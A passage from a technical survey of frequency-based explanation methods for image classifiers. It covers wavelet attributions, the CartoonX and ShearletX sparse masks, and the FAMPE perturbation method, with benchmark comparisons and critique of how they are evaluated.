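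Both wavelet methods put more weight on coarse scales for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, which agrees with the results from removing bands. But some of the preference for coarse scales exists before training. When Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18's trained weights with its initial ones, layer by layer, the path version's maps changed less than those from noisy copies. They attribute this to untrained networks' preference for low frequencies. The path version also multiplies each gradient by the coefficient's distance from the baseline, and photographs have their largest coefficients at coarse scales. This should reduce the effect of downsampling patterns at fine scales, whereas nothing in the version with noisy copies does so.

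### Sparse masks over wavelets and shearlets

A mask method looks for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's answer. CartoonX, from Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, searches for it among wavelet coefficients. If h are the coefficients, s is a mask with values from 0 to 1, and v is random noise with the typical mean and spread of each scale, CartoonX minimises

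E[d(Φ(x), Φ(y))] + λ · Σᵢ sᵢ

where y is the image rebuilt from s · h + (1 − s) · v, Φ is the network and d is the difference between its outputs. A larger λ gives a sparser mask.

CartoonX produces a simplified greyscale picture instead of a heat map. A few coefficients can cover a large blurred area, but sharp detail needs many, so the detail that remains probably mattered to the classification. For a photograph that the network classified as a sports car, CartoonX blurred out another car and some dogs. For a photograph of a man holding a dog, which the network labelled "diaper", the simplified picture looked like a man holding a baby. Blurred detail may still have been relevant in the original image, because the mask can drop anything that duplicates what it keeps.

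In a test on 100 ImageNet images, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues kept the highest-ranked coefficients and randomised the rest. With few coefficients kept, CartoonX preserved the network's output better than the pixel methods did. Random orderings of wavelet coefficients did no better than random orderings of pixels, so the wavelet basis alone does not explain CartoonX's advantage, although a coarse-to-fine ordering would have been a harder control. CartoonX took 45 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.48 seconds for Integrated Gradients, and some of its pictures were impossible to interpret.

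Masks can also create evidence, because an optimiser that can set every pixel's mask value freely can draw edges that the photograph does not contain. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows such a mask drawing an artificial barn on a photograph of a barn. The usual remedy is to force the mask to be smooth, but a smooth mask cannot separate fine detail from its surroundings.

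ShearletX masks shearlets, which are elongated wavelets at many angles that represent edges more efficiently than ordinary wavelets. It also penalises the total brightness of the picture it keeps, because CartoonX tended to leave blurred areas that took few coefficients to represent, whether or not the network's decision depended on them.

Masking shearlet coefficients provably cannot add edges to a continuous image. The coefficients shrink slowly at an edge as the scale gets finer, and very quickly in smooth areas. Multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly, so no smooth area can turn into an edge. A similar theorem holds for smooth wavelets. It does not cover Haar wavelets, which have jumps, and CartoonX produced pictures made of large square blocks when it used them.

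Digital images have a finest scale, so the theorem applies to them only approximately. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues therefore measured how many edge pixels each explanation added, relative to the number in the original image, using a ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. Free pixel masks added very many edge pixels, while smooth masks added almost none. ShearletX added slightly more than smooth masks, but few of the edges it added were visible.

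They also scored each explanation by dividing the share of the class probability it preserved by the share of the image's information it kept. An explanation that preserves 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. ShearletX scored higher than smooth masks on all three of their measures of information. Part of this advantage is expected, because ShearletX optimises directly for high probability and few coefficients. ShearletX is slow, taking 54 seconds per image compared with 8 for the same method with wavelets, because a 256 × 256 image has 49 shearlet coefficients for every pixel.

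### Perturbing low and high frequencies separately

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* uses frequency bands to produce a better pixel map. The method, FAMPE, modifies an earlier one called AttEXplore, which changes an image step by step until the network moves away from its answer. Each step has four parts:

1. Add a little noise to the image, take its Fourier transform and split it at a cut-off radius that encloses 90% of the image's power, not counting the average brightness.
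2. Multiply the low frequencies by α and the high ones by 1 − α, with separate random noise in each band, and transform the result back into an image.
3. Do this 20 times and average the gradients of the error.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the error.

A pixel's attribution is the sum, over ten steps, of the change in its value times its average gradient. AttEXplore computes attributions the same way but doesn't split the spectrum. The table compares the two methods on 1,000 ImageNet images per network. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box that people drew around the object.

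| Network | Best α | Insertion, AttEXplore | Insertion, FAMPE with best α | Pointing game, AttEXplore | Pointing game, FAMPE with best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.532 | 0.531 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.358 | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.291 | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.442 | 64.4% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.477 | 0.503 | 65.7% | 68.1% |

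Insertion scores improved on four of the five networks with almost no extra computation. The pointing game improved significantly only on MaxViT-T, which combines convolution with attention, and got significantly worse on Inception-v3. Choosing α separately for each image, using a short version of the insertion test, raised the insertion scores further, to 0.405 on ResNet-50 and 0.476 on MaxViT-T. But this selection optimises the same measure used to evaluate it, and on Inception-v3 it reduced the share of the attribution inside the boxes.

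On one convolutional network and on MaxViT-T, the best α was below 0.5, which favours high frequencies. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* suggests that α may indicate which band is most informative about a network's decisions. This is indirect evidence at best, because α and 1 − α scale the image itself as well as the noise. At α = 0.1, the network receives an image with a tenth of its usual coarse contrast, and the experiments do not separate the effect of scaling the image from that of scaling the noise. The "high" band also starts fairly low. On MaxViT-T, the cut-off was below 40 cycles per image for 661 of the 1,000 images, so the band contains many outlines as well as fine texture.
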